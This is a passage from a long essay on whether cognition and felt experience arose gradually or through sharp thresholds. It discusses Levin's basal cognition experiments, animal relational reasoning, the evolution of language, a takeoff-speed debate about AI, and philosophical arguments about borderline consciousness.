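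The experiment rules out a fixed list of movements but leaves other simple explanations open. Levin thinks the cells share an electrical pattern that represents the correct face. Alternatively, each organ might keep moving until the signals from its neighbours are right, as starlings can form a flock without any bird having a plan of its shape. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to change the electrical pattern and see whether the tissue builds something else.

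Flatworms can regrow a whole body from a piece. Levin's team altered the electrical pattern in such pieces, and they grew two heads. When the researchers later cut the two-headed worms, the new pieces also grew two heads, although their genes had not changed. This is good evidence that the electrical pattern helps to determine the body's form. The change to two heads is also a sharp transition, since a temporary treatment moved the worms from one stable body plan to another. The feedback model makes the same kind of transition when a large enough dose switches the protein on for good.

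Levin looks for the ability to reach the same goal by different means, which is more demanding than the error correction a thermostat performs. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives the example of a newt's kidney tubule. Normally, eight to ten cells surround its central channel. When experimenters produce newts with extra copies of their genome, the cells are larger and fewer of them build a tubule of the same size. When the cells are enormous, a single cell forms the same structure by bending around the channel instead of cooperating with others.

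In another of their examples, barium destroys a flatworm's head, but the worm grows a new one that works in barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes. Tadpoles with an eye grafted onto the tail can learn to respond to what it detects, even though the eye's nerve runs to the spinal cord instead of the brain. Levin also cites experiments in which trained flatworms lost their heads, grew new brains and kept some of their training. Together, these cases are much harder to dismiss as simple error correction than the tadpole's face alone.

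They still don't show that a brain does only what other tissue does on a larger scale. A doorbell and a computer both run on electric current, but more current won't make a doorbell calculate. Levin agrees that brains do "new and interesting things". He told hbarjournal that he has never seen full generative language or long-term planning in simpler systems, and that such abilities may appear only at particular levels. Thresholds are therefore possible even if every cell shares the underlying machinery.

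### From 5 to 95 percent living tissue

Levin's series of hybrids runs from robots with 5 percent living tissue to humans with 5 percent machinery. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he asks whether a cyborg from the middle, half human cells and half circuitry, is a machine or a living being. He thinks anyone who looks for a clean line between the two cannot answer the question.

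This is a version of the puzzle of the heap, which philosophers call the sorites paradox. It applies to the series as follows:

- A robot with 5 percent living tissue is a mere machine.
- One more percentage point of living tissue never turns a mere machine into something else.
- Therefore, a human with an implant, who is 95 percent living tissue, is a mere machine.

The same reasoning works in the other direction. A human with an implant is a person, and losing one percentage point never changes that, so the robot is a person too. Both arguments reach absurd conclusions from steps that sound reasonable, so something must be wrong with the steps. The lack of a clear line can't prove that the two ends are alike, because it would prove both that everything in the series is a machine and that everything in it is a person.

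Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this argument. Timothy Williamson argues that there is an exact line but nobody can know where it is. Kit Fine proposes that a vague word allows many acceptable lines, and that a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. On his view, the robot is definitely a machine, the human definitely isn't, and the cyborg is borderline. Others hold that truth comes in degrees, so each step makes "this is a mere machine" slightly less true. All three views preserve the difference between the robot and the human.

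The series may also contain a steep change. For example, an engineer might take a very large sheet of cells, arranged like the squares of a chessboard, and replace cells at random with inert plastic. If each cell passes electrical signals only to the four cells that share a side with it, a signal can cross the sheet only if more than about 59 percent of the cells are still alive. If the cells also pass signals diagonally, the threshold drops to about 41 percent. Levin is right that nothing special happens to his neighbour between 49 and 51 percent, but the sheet without diagonal signalling loses its ability to carry a signal across when the share of living cells falls from 60 to 58 percent.

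If the engineer used chips that pass on signals as well as cells do, the threshold would disappear, because signals could cross at any percentage. We therefore learn little from the share of living tissue until we know what the other parts do. Real hybrids differ in this respect. *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* describes robots that crawl, swim or grip with living muscle, and systems that use living neurons to control movement or insect antennae to detect chemicals. A robot with living muscles and a computer controller could contain as much living tissue as one with electric motors and a controller made of neurons, but only the second would depend on living cells to decide how to move.

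A better experiment would change one function at a time and test for learning each time. *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* comes close with its comparison of cultured cells. Those that receive sensory feedback and can act on their surroundings respond in a more goal-directed and anticipatory way than those without a body. The feedback can make this difference without any change in the amount of living tissue.

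People's judgements don't follow the percentage either. *The Eternal Robot* describes an experiment in which participants rated humanness and robotness along a series between human and robot in which parts are exchanged. For a given number of exchanged parts, the two ratings did not add up to 100 percent, and the gap was large in the middle. Participants apparently don't assume that whatever is no longer a robot must be human. We would expect this if the middle consists of borderline cases, but it is evidence about how people use the words, and abilities could still change steeply anywhere in the series.

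### Is basal cognition trivial?

A critic can object that Levin finds cognition everywhere because his definition covers almost everything. In the hbarjournal interview, he sets two conditions for the simplest kind of cognition. A system must have some ability to reach a goal by different means, and its behaviour must not depend entirely on what is pushing and pulling on it at that moment. He thinks that even elementary particles meet both conditions. According to the physicist Chris Fields, whom he consulted, things that don't meet them could exist only in a universe where nothing ever happened.

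If that is right, cognition never began, so it makes no sense to ask whether it began suddenly. The continuity claim would then hold only because of how cognition was defined, and experiments on gene networks could not add support for it.

Broad definitions of learning and goals have the same problem, because they can also include simple objects. *Associative learning in biochemical networks* models a tank of reacting chemicals that keeps a trace of having received two growth factors at the same time. Biswas and colleagues count a system as having memory if past experience specifically changes its future behaviour. By that standard, a sheet of paper that folds easily along an old crease arguably has memory. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* describes models of gene networks that reach "goal states" despite disturbances, but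 the same description can apply to a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after being pushed.

Levin replies that a system's place on the scale, which experiments have to establish, matters more than whether it is on the scale at all. The gene-network tests also rule some systems out, since random networks did not show similar memory. These are good replies to the charge that his research is empty, but they don't show that cognition began gradually or how steeply particular abilities rise along the scale. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, also treats cognition as a graded capacity, but a definition is not evidence that the capacity rose smoothly.

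Other philosophers prefer a stricter definition. Fred Adams argues that processing information isn't enough for cognition, which requires states that represent the world and can misrepresent it. Tree rings carry information about past droughts but can't misrepresent them. On this view, the kidney cells have some of the machinery that brains use for memory, but no cognition. A strict definition can beg the question too, since defining cognition as something only brains can do makes it true by definition that cognition began with brains. Both sides can avoid this by choosing a measurable ability and asking how it arose.

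### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg, a neurobiologist, and Eva Jablonka, an evolutionary biologist, have proposed such an ability. Many simple animals can link a single cue, such as a touch or a smell, to a reward or a punishment. Ginsburg and Jablonka contrast this with unlimited associative learning, in which an animal can:

- learn about a new combination of features as distinct from the features themselves
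- connect two events that are separated by a gap in time
- use something it has learned as the basis for learning something else
- change the value it gives to a cue when circumstances change.

They attribute this ability to most vertebrates, some arthropods (including insects), and cephalopods such as octopuses. They think it first evolved around the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, and marks a major transition to minimal consciousness. They borrowed the idea of a marker from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who looked for a single trait that would show that all the essential parts of a living system were present.

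A marker can appear partway through a gradual change rather than at a threshold, as the first frost marks winter after the temperature has been falling for weeks. Learning about combinations could also have improved gradually. If an animal can detect 20 features, such as colours, smells and sounds, the number of different stimuli it can learn about depends on how many features it can combine.

| Most features the animal can combine | Different stimuli it can learn about |
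|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 210 |
| 3 | 1,350 |
| 5 | 21,699 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

Ginsburg and Jablonka call some associative learning unlimited because an animal could never exhaust the possibilities in its lifetime. A short-lived animal might meet this condition when it can combine three features, and a long-lived one when it can combine five. The number of possibilities rises steeply with the number of features, and nothing else has to change for an animal to meet the condition, so "unlimited" describes a range rather than a single threshold.

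A threshold could still exist if all four abilities depend on one mechanism, perhaps a shared memory that signals from different senses must reach before any of the abilities can work. Animals should then usually have all four abilities or none. If the abilities evolved separately, many animals should have only one or two, and unlimited associative learning would be a convenient name for the upper part of a continuum.

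Slugs are more useful for deciding between these possibilities than a rat and a jellyfish, which are too far apart for a comparison to settle the question. In 1981 Christie Sahley and colleagues taught garden slugs to avoid the smell of carrot by pairing it with a bitter chemical. They then paired the smell of potato with the smell of carrot, and the slugs began to avoid potato too, although the potato smell had never been paired with anything bitter. The slugs had used one lesson as the basis for another, which is the third ability on the list. If slugs lack the other three, the abilities can evolve separately, but if they have all four, biologists will have to look for the transition in animals with even simpler nervous systems.

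## From ape to human

Biologists can look for the beginnings of associative learning in living slugs and worms, but they can't do the same for the step from ape to human, because every other species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, six or seven million years ago, has died out. With only living apes and humans left to test, they can't tell a smooth rise in intelligence from a jump.

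Charles Darwin thought that the minds of apes and humans differ in degree and not in kind, but in *The Descent of Man* he called the difference immense. He thought it would remain so even if people had improved an ape as much as they have improved the dog from the wolf. He argued that the gap between a lamprey's mind and an ape's is wider still, yet "numberless gradations" connect the two. This suggests that small steps can cover a great distance. It doesn't show that the change from ape to human was smooth, since the size of a gap doesn't determine whether it contains a threshold.

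### Relations between relations

The best-known attack on Darwin's view is *Darwin's mistake*, by the psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008). They accept that human and animal minds both evolved by natural selection, but argue that there is a deep break in how they work. Many animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as which of two objects is larger, but on this view only humans reason about relations between relations. Preschool children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. They match the nest to the doghouse by its role, although the two look nothing alike.

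Animals do pass a test that seems to require this. In relational matching, an animal shown two identical objects has to choose another identical pair, and an animal shown two different objects has to choose another pair whose objects differ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks. Psychologists measure variety as entropy, which is zero when all the pictures are alike and log₂ *n* when all *n* of them differ. A display of 16 different pictures has an entropy of 4, while a display of two has an entropy of only 1.

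In a 2001 experiment, two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all identical or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did as well as before. The baboons still matched identical icons but fell to chance with different ones. An animal that judges variety would be expected to do this, because the smaller sample left the entropy of identical icons at zero but lowered that of different icons from 4 to 1. In another study, baboons learned to sort pairs by whether the two items looked the same. They then needed an average of 14,576 more trials to learn to sort pairs by category, so that two foods or two non-foods counted as the same.

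The evidence for analogy in animals comes almost entirely from a chimpanzee named Sarah. She completed analogies between shapes, but later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and pattern. She also judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody has repeated that result with her or any other animal.

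Other tests were less conclusive. Chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature soda can in a scale model of a room, and six of seven then found the real can in the real room. When all the hiding places looked the same and only position could help, two of seven succeeded. The four positions never changed, so those two might have memorised which spot in the model matched which spot in the room. Hooded crows learned to choose between neighbouring colours in a series of five. Some then chose correctly between two colours they had never seen paired, even though the experimenters had rewarded the wrong one far more often. Penn and colleagues accept that these crows had a mental ordering of the colours, but not that they understood why an ordering lets them infer the correct choice.

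Penn and colleagues conclude that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of such reasoning in animals. The baboon experiment supports them, because it separated variety from sameness and the baboons responded to variety. The scale-model test is inconclusive, because nobody knows how the two chimpanzees passed it. To learn more, researchers would have to move the hiding places before every trial.

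### What kind of break?

Thomas Suddendorf, a psychologist who studies how the human mind evolved, argues that the human mind looks discontinuous with other minds because all our close relatives are extinct (Suddendorf, 2008). The philosopher Carrie Figdor notes in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* (2022) that if a trait belongs to the whole human branch, it became unique to our species simply because the rest of the branch died out. She also warns that appearances are a poor guide to whether a trait is new. A narwhal's tusk and a human canine, for example, are the same tooth modified in different ways.

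Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, complained that Penn and colleagues had largely ignored what "degree" and "kind" mean. He revived a scheme by the philosopher Mortimer Adler, who distinguished four sorts of difference between species:

- **Degree.** One species has more of a trait than another, with intermediates between them.
- **Apparent difference in kind.** The trait seems absent in one species because it is very faint there and the intermediates are missing.
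- **Superficial difference in kind.** An underlying quantity varies continuously, but the trait changes when that quantity passes a threshold, as water freezes when it cools.
- **Radical difference in kind.** One species has a wholly new ingredient, such as a soul.

Burghardt took Penn and colleagues to be claiming a superficial difference in kind. But they wrote in a footnote that all differences in biology are "ultimately a matter of degree" and that gaps between species largely result from lost intermediates, which reads more like a claim of an apparent difference. In their reply to critics, they added that if every organism that ever lived were still alive, there would be no discontinuity to speak of. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues later gave continuity a formal definition in *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin's-Mistake Debate* and used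 it to decide the dispute in favour of Penn and colleagues, but a definition can't make up for the missing evidence from extinct intermediate species.

The paper therefore barely weakens the claim that intelligence arose in small steps, but it poses a stronger challenge to the idea that one mechanism accounts for every step. Penn and colleagues propose that humans have an extra system for handling roles, added to the one we share with other animals, and they doubt that a larger brain alone could have produced it. Two critics, José Luis Bermúdez and Derek Bickerton, objected that this renames the human ability without explaining where it came from. Others suspected that the animals' upbringing accounted for the difference. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests giving animals the early experiences that lead children to relational thought,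 once psychologists know what those are.

### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so a count of its cells shows no sign of an extra system. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the nuclei in small samples. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain. They had already worked out how neuron numbers increase with brain size across other primates, and that rule predicted about 93 billion for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, roughly the size of ours. In rodents, neurons get larger as they get more numerous, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

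The human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, roughly twice as many as the cortex of a great ape. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has fewer than 6 billion. These counts fit the idea that human intelligence came from enlarging an ordinary primate brain, though they don't show whether the connections between neurons also changed.

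Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, explain how enlargement could be enough. They argue that evolution increased the amount of information the whole brain can store and pass between its parts, and that language, analogy, tool-making and reasoning about other minds all improved as a result. They predict that animals will partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, that humans will do better even at very simple tasks, and that small increases in capacity can produce new abilities. Their evidence for the second prediction includes the following comparisons.

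| Task | Humans | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Find the odd object among three, 90% correct | 203 trials at ages 3 to 5; 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees 2,208 trials; monkeys 3,508; cats and raccoons at chance after 4,800 |
| Tell sequences apart, 90% correct | 30 trials | Macaques 400 trials |
| Remember pictures | More than 2,500 in five hours | Baboons 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years |
| Find matching pairs of cards | 12 cards tracked | Chimpanzees and macaques fewer than 4 |

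The tasks use arbitrary objects, so a special faculty for language or social life would not obviously help with them. But the progression in the first row looks uneven. Monkeys needed 1.6 times as many trials as chimpanzees, and chimpanzees needed 11 times as many as young children. Children come to such tests with language and years of practice at games, which may account for some of the gap.

Cantlon and Piantadosi attach special importance to being able to hold four items in memory. Recognising that ABAB repeats AB takes all four items, and an analogy relates four things. A computer model that searched for rules shorter than the data they explain had none to find until it could hold four or five items, so a learner with a smaller memory could only memorise the data.

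This could be a threshold or a steep, smooth rise. Suppose an animal remembers each item with probability *r*, independently of the others. Its chance of remembering all four is *r*⁴, which is 6 percent when *r* is 0.5 and 66 percent when *r* is 0.9. Memory that improves less than twofold, with no jump, lets the animal see the pattern about ten times as often. Children's development also looks gradual. Cantlon and Piantadosi place the change between ages three and five, but they cite work that puts reasoning about four-part relations at age 11.

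They cite a theorem from computer science as further evidence for a threshold. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*) as its input of *n* symbols gets longer, it can recognise only the patterns that a machine with a fixed memory could recognise. Above that limit, new kinds of pattern become possible. But the theorem is about inputs that can grow forever. A brain doesn't get larger when someone utters a longer sentence, so chimpanzees and humans are both below the limit. For them, more memory gradually increases the depth of the patterns they can recognise.

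### What would count against the capacity account

An animal with more capacity than a human but no human-like reasoning would be a problem for Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory. Danish researchers reported in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as humans have. Cantlon and Piantadosi emphasise the density of neurons as well as their number, and whale neurons are not densely packed. The whale may therefore be consistent with their theory, but this means that a neuron count alone doesn't measure capacity.

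Chimpanzees that learned to touch briefly flashed numerals in order pose a second problem. After a year of practice, they recalled five positions about as well as people, and with six they scored 65 percent to the humans' 80. If chimpanzees can hold five items, an inability to hold four can't by itself explain why they struggle with analogies. The theory needs a measure of capacity that researchers can take before they see how an animal reasons, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly.

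Cantlon and Piantadosi also count animals' successes at relational matching as partial success at relational reasoning, while Penn and colleagues think the animals are only judging how varied each display is (its entropy). Researchers could test the two accounts by training apes on displays matched for entropy and then changing only the roles of the objects. If performance improved steadily with memory capacity, that would favour Cantlon and Piantadosi. If animals with ample memory still never used roles, that would favour the view that humans have an extra system.

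Other researchers look for the explanation outside the individual brain. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) attributes human achievement to the sharing of information in communities and across generations, not to computing power. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends this view in the Harvard Magazine article *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). Culture could have a threshold even if brains do not. Suppose each generation forgets 10 percent of its skills and invents new ones equal to 9 percent. After 100 generations, the stock of skills shrinks to about a third of its original size. If each generation invents 11 percent instead, the stock nearly triples. A slight improvement in memory or teaching could therefore be enough to make a species' culture grow instead of fade.

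### Can there be half of Merge?

The linguist Noam Chomsky has made the most explicit argument for a sudden origin. In his theory, human grammar depends on an operation called Merge, which combines two items into a unit. It can join "the" and "book" into {the, book}, then join that unit to "bought" to make {bought, {the, book}}, and so on without limit. Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argued in 2016 that such an operation is either present or absent, because no series of small steps leads from a finite number of sentences to an infinite one. They concluded that a single mutation produced Merge by causing a small rewiring of the brain. The biologist Richard Dawkins, usually a committed gradualist, agreed that there is no such thing as half-recursion and found a single large mutation not totally implausible.

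*Language evolution and complexity considerations* (Martins and Boeckx, 2019) describes the "no half-Merge fallacy", the inference that Merge must have come from a single mutation because half of it is hard to picture. Merge is simple as a description of what speakers do, but it doesn't follow that the brain circuits behind it are simple, or that one mutation could build them. By the same reasoning, walking on two legs would need a single mutation, because half-bipedalism is also hard to picture.

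Martins and Boeckx also doubt that Merge is a single operation. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the links between nouns and verbs are nested, with "the dog chased" inside "the cat escaped". In some Swiss German sentences the links cross, which takes more memory to keep track of. Linguists handle the two patterns with external and internal Merge, and one could have evolved long before the other. Martins and Boeckx claim only that the logic of grammar doesn't rule this out, not that it happened.

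The infinite number of sentences is an idealisation. Most people cannot follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding. An ancestor who could manage one level would have had something like half of the practical ability. Chomsky's defenders can fairly reply that a person who knows how to multiply has the whole rule, even if they need pencil and paper for large numbers. But natural selection acts on what people can do with the rule.

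A single mutation also has to escape accidental loss. Its chance *S* of doing so follows the same equation as the giant cluster in a random network, with *c* now the average number of copies that each copy leaves in the next generation. With a 10 percent advantage, which is enormous for evolution, *c* is 1.1 and *S* is 0.18, so the mutation would still disappear about four times in five. Mutations with very large benefits also rarely arise. Martins and Boeckx report a population model, built on Berwick and Chomsky's own assumptions, in which several mutations with smaller benefits were much more likely than one with a large benefit. Grammar could still have appeared abruptly, because the last of several small mutations could have completed a circuit that did nothing useful without it.

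### Fast change and discontinuous change

A 2026 paper in *Mind & Language* argues against gradualism as the default view of human cognition, calling it "neither theoretically required nor empirically well supported". Evolutionary biology has clear cases of rapid, major changes in organisms, and the paper finds no principled reason why cognition should be an exception.

A "rapid" change can be a quick series of small steps or a single jump. In 1971 biologists moved five pairs of Italian wall lizards to a small Croatian island. Within 36 years, their descendants had larger heads and valves in the gut that help them digest plants. That is extremely fast, but the change may still have been continuous, since there was time for some thirty generations of small changes. In the pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis*, by contrast, a change in one gene reverses the direction in which the shell coils. This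 change is discontinuous however long the new form takes to spread, because no intermediate shell coils halfway between left and right.

A gradualist can answer that the snail only builds a mirror image of something it could already build. A new ability might need many coordinated parts, and Martins and Boeckx know of no case in which a single mutation produced a new behaviour. This is a good reason to think that leaps to complex abilities are rare. But it is empirical evidence, and the *Mind & Language* paper is right that the theory of evolution doesn't settle the matter in advance.

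In the human fossil record, brain size appears to have grown quickly but continuously. Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution* dates a dramatic rise in the rate of human evolution to the appearance of our genus, *Homo*, about two million years ago. But Neuroscience News's *Human Brains Evolved Gradually, Not in Sudden Leaps* describes a study of fossils spanning seven million years, which found that brains grew gradually within each species. Growth from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in three million years averages less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. If all the growth had happened in a tenth of that time, the average would still be less than a tenth of a cubic centimetre, far less than the difference between most pairs of siblings. Skulls can't show whether any ability rose as smoothly as brain size did.

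### Does the gap between apes and humans predict a jump in AI?

Two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, have drawn opposite lessons from this history. Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that evolution produced a very large gain in ability from relatively small changes. Human brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a few million years separate the two species, whereas apes took hundreds of millions of years to evolve from the first animals with brains. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing close to that. If the last few changes to a mind can matter so much, AI developers might also make a small improvement to a system of limited use and get one far more capable than they are.

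Christiano answered in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that natural selection favoured chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, and that skill at science or at building up a culture did little to help chimpanzees do either. This would explain why fairly simple changes could greatly improve those skills once selection began to favour them. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities. If a simple change would make a system much more useful, somebody will probably have already made it in a weaker system, so he expects a somewhat worse version of any powerful AI to come first.

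The two returned to the question in a written conversation in 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that developers can work steadily towards the crucial ability, since they may not know what it is until they have it. A company can improve the results it measures for years without reaching that ability, much as natural selection improved apes without giving them human intelligence. Christiano expected many competing companies to find and sell partial versions along the way. Their main disagreement about the ape-human gap is therefore whether the decisive ability was under selection before it took off. Neuron counts and proof that brains grew gradually can't settle this.

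Christiano expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even the four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 percent a year, faster than any in history, but it would give people some years of warning. Yudkowsky thinks the most dangerous systems could arrive before the economy has had time to change that much.

They also looked for a prediction on which they differed. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. If the two forecasts followed entirely from the two theories, this result would move someone from even odds to 2 to 1 in favor of Yudkowsky's theory. The evidence is weaker than that because both men were also guessing how hard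 Olympiad problems are for a computer.

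## Whether felt experience can come in degrees

Neuron counts, language tests and Olympiad medals concern what a brain or a machine can do, and none of them shows whether it feels anything. Felt experience, such as the hurt of a pinch or the way a ripe tomato looks, is what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. Many follow Thomas Nagel in saying that a creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature.

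Felt experience is the hardest case for the continuity claim. Psychologists can measure an ability by performance, so an animal that succeeds 17 percent of the time has part of it, but nobody can measure how much a snail feels. Many philosophers also think a snail couldn't partly feel, because either there is something it is like to be a snail or there isn't.

### The gradualist argument

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, starts from materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical. His argument runs as follows:

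1. Sensing, nervous systems and behaviour evolved gradually.
2. If materialism is true, experience must have arisen gradually too.
3. An opponent may object that experience is simply present or absent, so it must have switched on at some moment.
4. But a sudden switch on top of smoothly changing biology looks dualist, as if experience were something separate from the body.
5. The opponent can avoid dualism only if the biology itself went through something like a phase transition.

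Godfrey-Smith accepts that such a transition is possible in principle and doesn't try to show that none took place. Under his argument, believers in a sudden start therefore have to find a sharp change in the nervous system. This is a fairer demand than Levin's request for a single indivisible change.

He cautions that experience could have evolved gradually without being ancient. Some theories tie it to complex capacities such as working memory, which could have evolved in small steps and still exist only in mammals. He also cautions that coming in degrees wouldn't make experience widespread, just as it doesn't make more people tall that height comes in degrees.

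Godfrey-Smith, however, doubts that experience varies along a single scale, as height does. He thinks that when a driver is absorbed in tomorrow's plans, the road, the seat, hunger and mood all affect how the drive feels, even if the driver attends to none of them. Other animals may have a different mix of such features, so he refuses to give each species a score such as 0.2 or 0.6.

He also sketches how experience might have developed. All cells sense their surroundings and respond. The first nervous systems probably coordinated movement. *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish, still has four separate nerve nets with different jobs. The worm *C. elegans*, with only about 300 neurons, can compensate for the effects of its own movements on its senses, which is a simple way of telling itself from the world. In the Cambrian period, predators and prey came to depend much more on vision and fast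 movement. Humans combine all these features, and we call the result experience, but each feature may have its own history.

Godfrey-Smith compares felt experience to life. A virus has some of the capacities of living things and lacks others, and once biologists know everything it does, the only question left is whether to call it alive. The comparison works only if experience is nothing more than a cluster of features. Someone who knew everything a snail's nerves do might still wonder whether the snail feels anything, and Godfrey-Smith's opponents insist that this question has a yes-or-no answer.

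### Something or nothing

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who edits the journal *Animal Sentience*, calls a state sentient if it feels like something to be in it. Cows have such states and cars don't. In *Feeling vs. Moving*, he accepts that feelings vary in quality, intensity and duration, since a hard kick feels worse than a light tap. But he holds that the capacity to feel anything, however faintly or briefly, is all-or-none. He treats this as obvious and doesn't argue for it.

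Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen made a similar claim in a 2016 paper about anaesthesia and brain damage. They compared having a point of view to being a member of the United Nations, which a country either is or isn't. They argued that a mildly sedated person may be aware of less than someone fully awake, but is just as conscious. Godfrey-Smith replies that a point of view can be more or less definite.

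Two philosophers have turned the intuition into an argument. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares experience to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives out any light. He argues that whenever a case is borderline, some description of it lets any competent speaker see why. For instance, a man may be borderline tall, and his height of 5 feet 10 inches explains why. In his view, no physical description could do this for experience, because we can conceive of a "zombie", a being that is physically identical to a person but feels nothing. Describing someone slowly falling asleep doesn't help either, because the description leaves open that experience stops at an exact moment.

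Michael Antony reached the same conclusion in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague* (2008) by asking what we would have to vary to imagine a borderline case. We can imagine borderline baldness by picturing people with less and less hair, but experience has no comparable feature to vary. We can't use having a point of view, because that already implies experience, and brain structure is the right thing to vary only if certain theories of experience are true.

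Antony's earlier paper, *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common theories that tie experience to complex physical or functional properties are false. Materialists who hold such theories therefore have good reason to suspect that the concept is wrong.

### Borderline consciousness

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that for some creatures or states, there is no definite answer to whether any experience is present, even though nobody can imagine being in such a state. He reaches this view by ruling out three alternatives.

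| Option | Schwitzgebel's assessment |
|---|---|
| Nothing is conscious | Very hard to believe, and the same question returns for whatever concept replaces consciousness |
| Everything is conscious | Very hard to believe, and most supporters still have to say which combinations of particles count |
| A sharp line separates the conscious from the rest | Most theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees |
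| Some cases are borderline | Hard to imagine, but not contradictory |

Schwitzgebel thinks the demand to imagine a borderline state is self-defeating. In a borderline state, it isn't settled whether the state feels like anything, so anyone who imagines how it feels has imagined a different state. He compares the demand to insisting that a borderline shade of green match a sample of definite green. He replies to Antony and Simon that people can use a concept well without understanding its borderline cases. In 1500, people might have thought that gold shades gradually into lead and that life has a sharp boundary, and they would have been wrong about both.

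This reply removes an objection to borderline consciousness but is not evidence for it. The evidence has to come from his case against a sharp line, which he divides into two versions.

In the first case, experience arrives all at once, as ice does when water freezes. Many properties of water change together when it freezes, but Schwitzgebel finds no similar set of changes that always accompanies the start of experience. Waking up, for example, changes a great deal at once, but people already have experiences when they dream. If experience can change enormously while memory, attention and planning hardly change, then experience seems to do almost nothing.

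Schwitzgebel calls the second version the Luminous Penny View. In this version, experience starts with a tiny amount, as wealth starts with a first penny. He asks which animal has only that tiny amount. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and the search for the minimum soon leads to things as simple as thermostats.

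This objection is weaker if felt experience increases steeply just past its threshold, as the size of the largest cluster does in explosive percolation. Few species would then ever have had only a small degree of felt experience, and those few could all be extinct.

Even so, a materialist should probably accept that borderline states exist, because brains are finite and no finite system has a perfectly sharp transition. But this is a much weaker conclusion than the continuity claim. Water passes through intermediate states as it freezes, yet freezing is still a sharp transition. Schwitzgebel says his argument is compatible with evidence that sudden transitions into consciousness are typical. Gradualism requires a wide borderline zone among living animals, but he leaves open whether the zone is narrow, perhaps only jellyfish and their relatives, or stretches from jellyfish to lizards.

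Experiments on people can at least measure the in-between zone for a single perception. When researchers flash a picture for 200 milliseconds and then cover it with another pattern, most people report seeing it. At 30 milliseconds they usually don't, and at intermediate durations they are often unsure. Repeating an intermediate flash many times would show whether brain responses fall into two clusters, as expected if perception switches on abruptly, or gather around a middle value. Schwitzgebel notes that signals often spread quickly through the brain once they pass a certain strength, but that researchers sometimes record intermediate responses.

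Such experiments rely on people's reports, which snails can't give. The philosopher Christian de Weerd similarly objects that evolutionary accounts of consciousness lack the tools to separate conscious from unconscious processing. In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit answers that evolutionary biologists can also use human experiments, and that human evidence becomes less reliable for more distantly related animals. Both points seem right, but together they mean the evidence is weakest for the animals in which experience may have begun.

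Schwitzgebel concludes that we should expect borderline consciousness by default wherever tiny steps connect an unconscious case to a conscious one. He has argued that experience has a graded basis, so this default has support that a pseudo-null lacks. Engineers could also build some of the steps. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* points out that an AI system could make information available to some of its parts but not others. If consciousness consists in sharing information widely, such a system might be a borderline case.

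### Levin on consciousness

Philosophers who accept continuity but reject borderline cases can also say that experience never began. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* describes how Michael Tye could find neither a borderline case nor a sharp line, and concluded that the basic constituents of matter already have consciousness. The psychologist Max Velmans similarly argues that every theory in which consciousness starts suddenly requires a "miracle", and that avoiding one may mean treating consciousness as basic, like matter and energy.

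In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin also extends the continuity claim to consciousness and says we should ask "what kind and how much". He makes no strong claims about consciousness because it doesn't yet much affect his laboratory's experiments, but he does think it "goes all the way down". In the Thought Economics interview, he says that he judges other people to be conscious by about four criteria, and that most of our organs meet them. We can't feel our liver being conscious, just as we can't feel other people being conscious.

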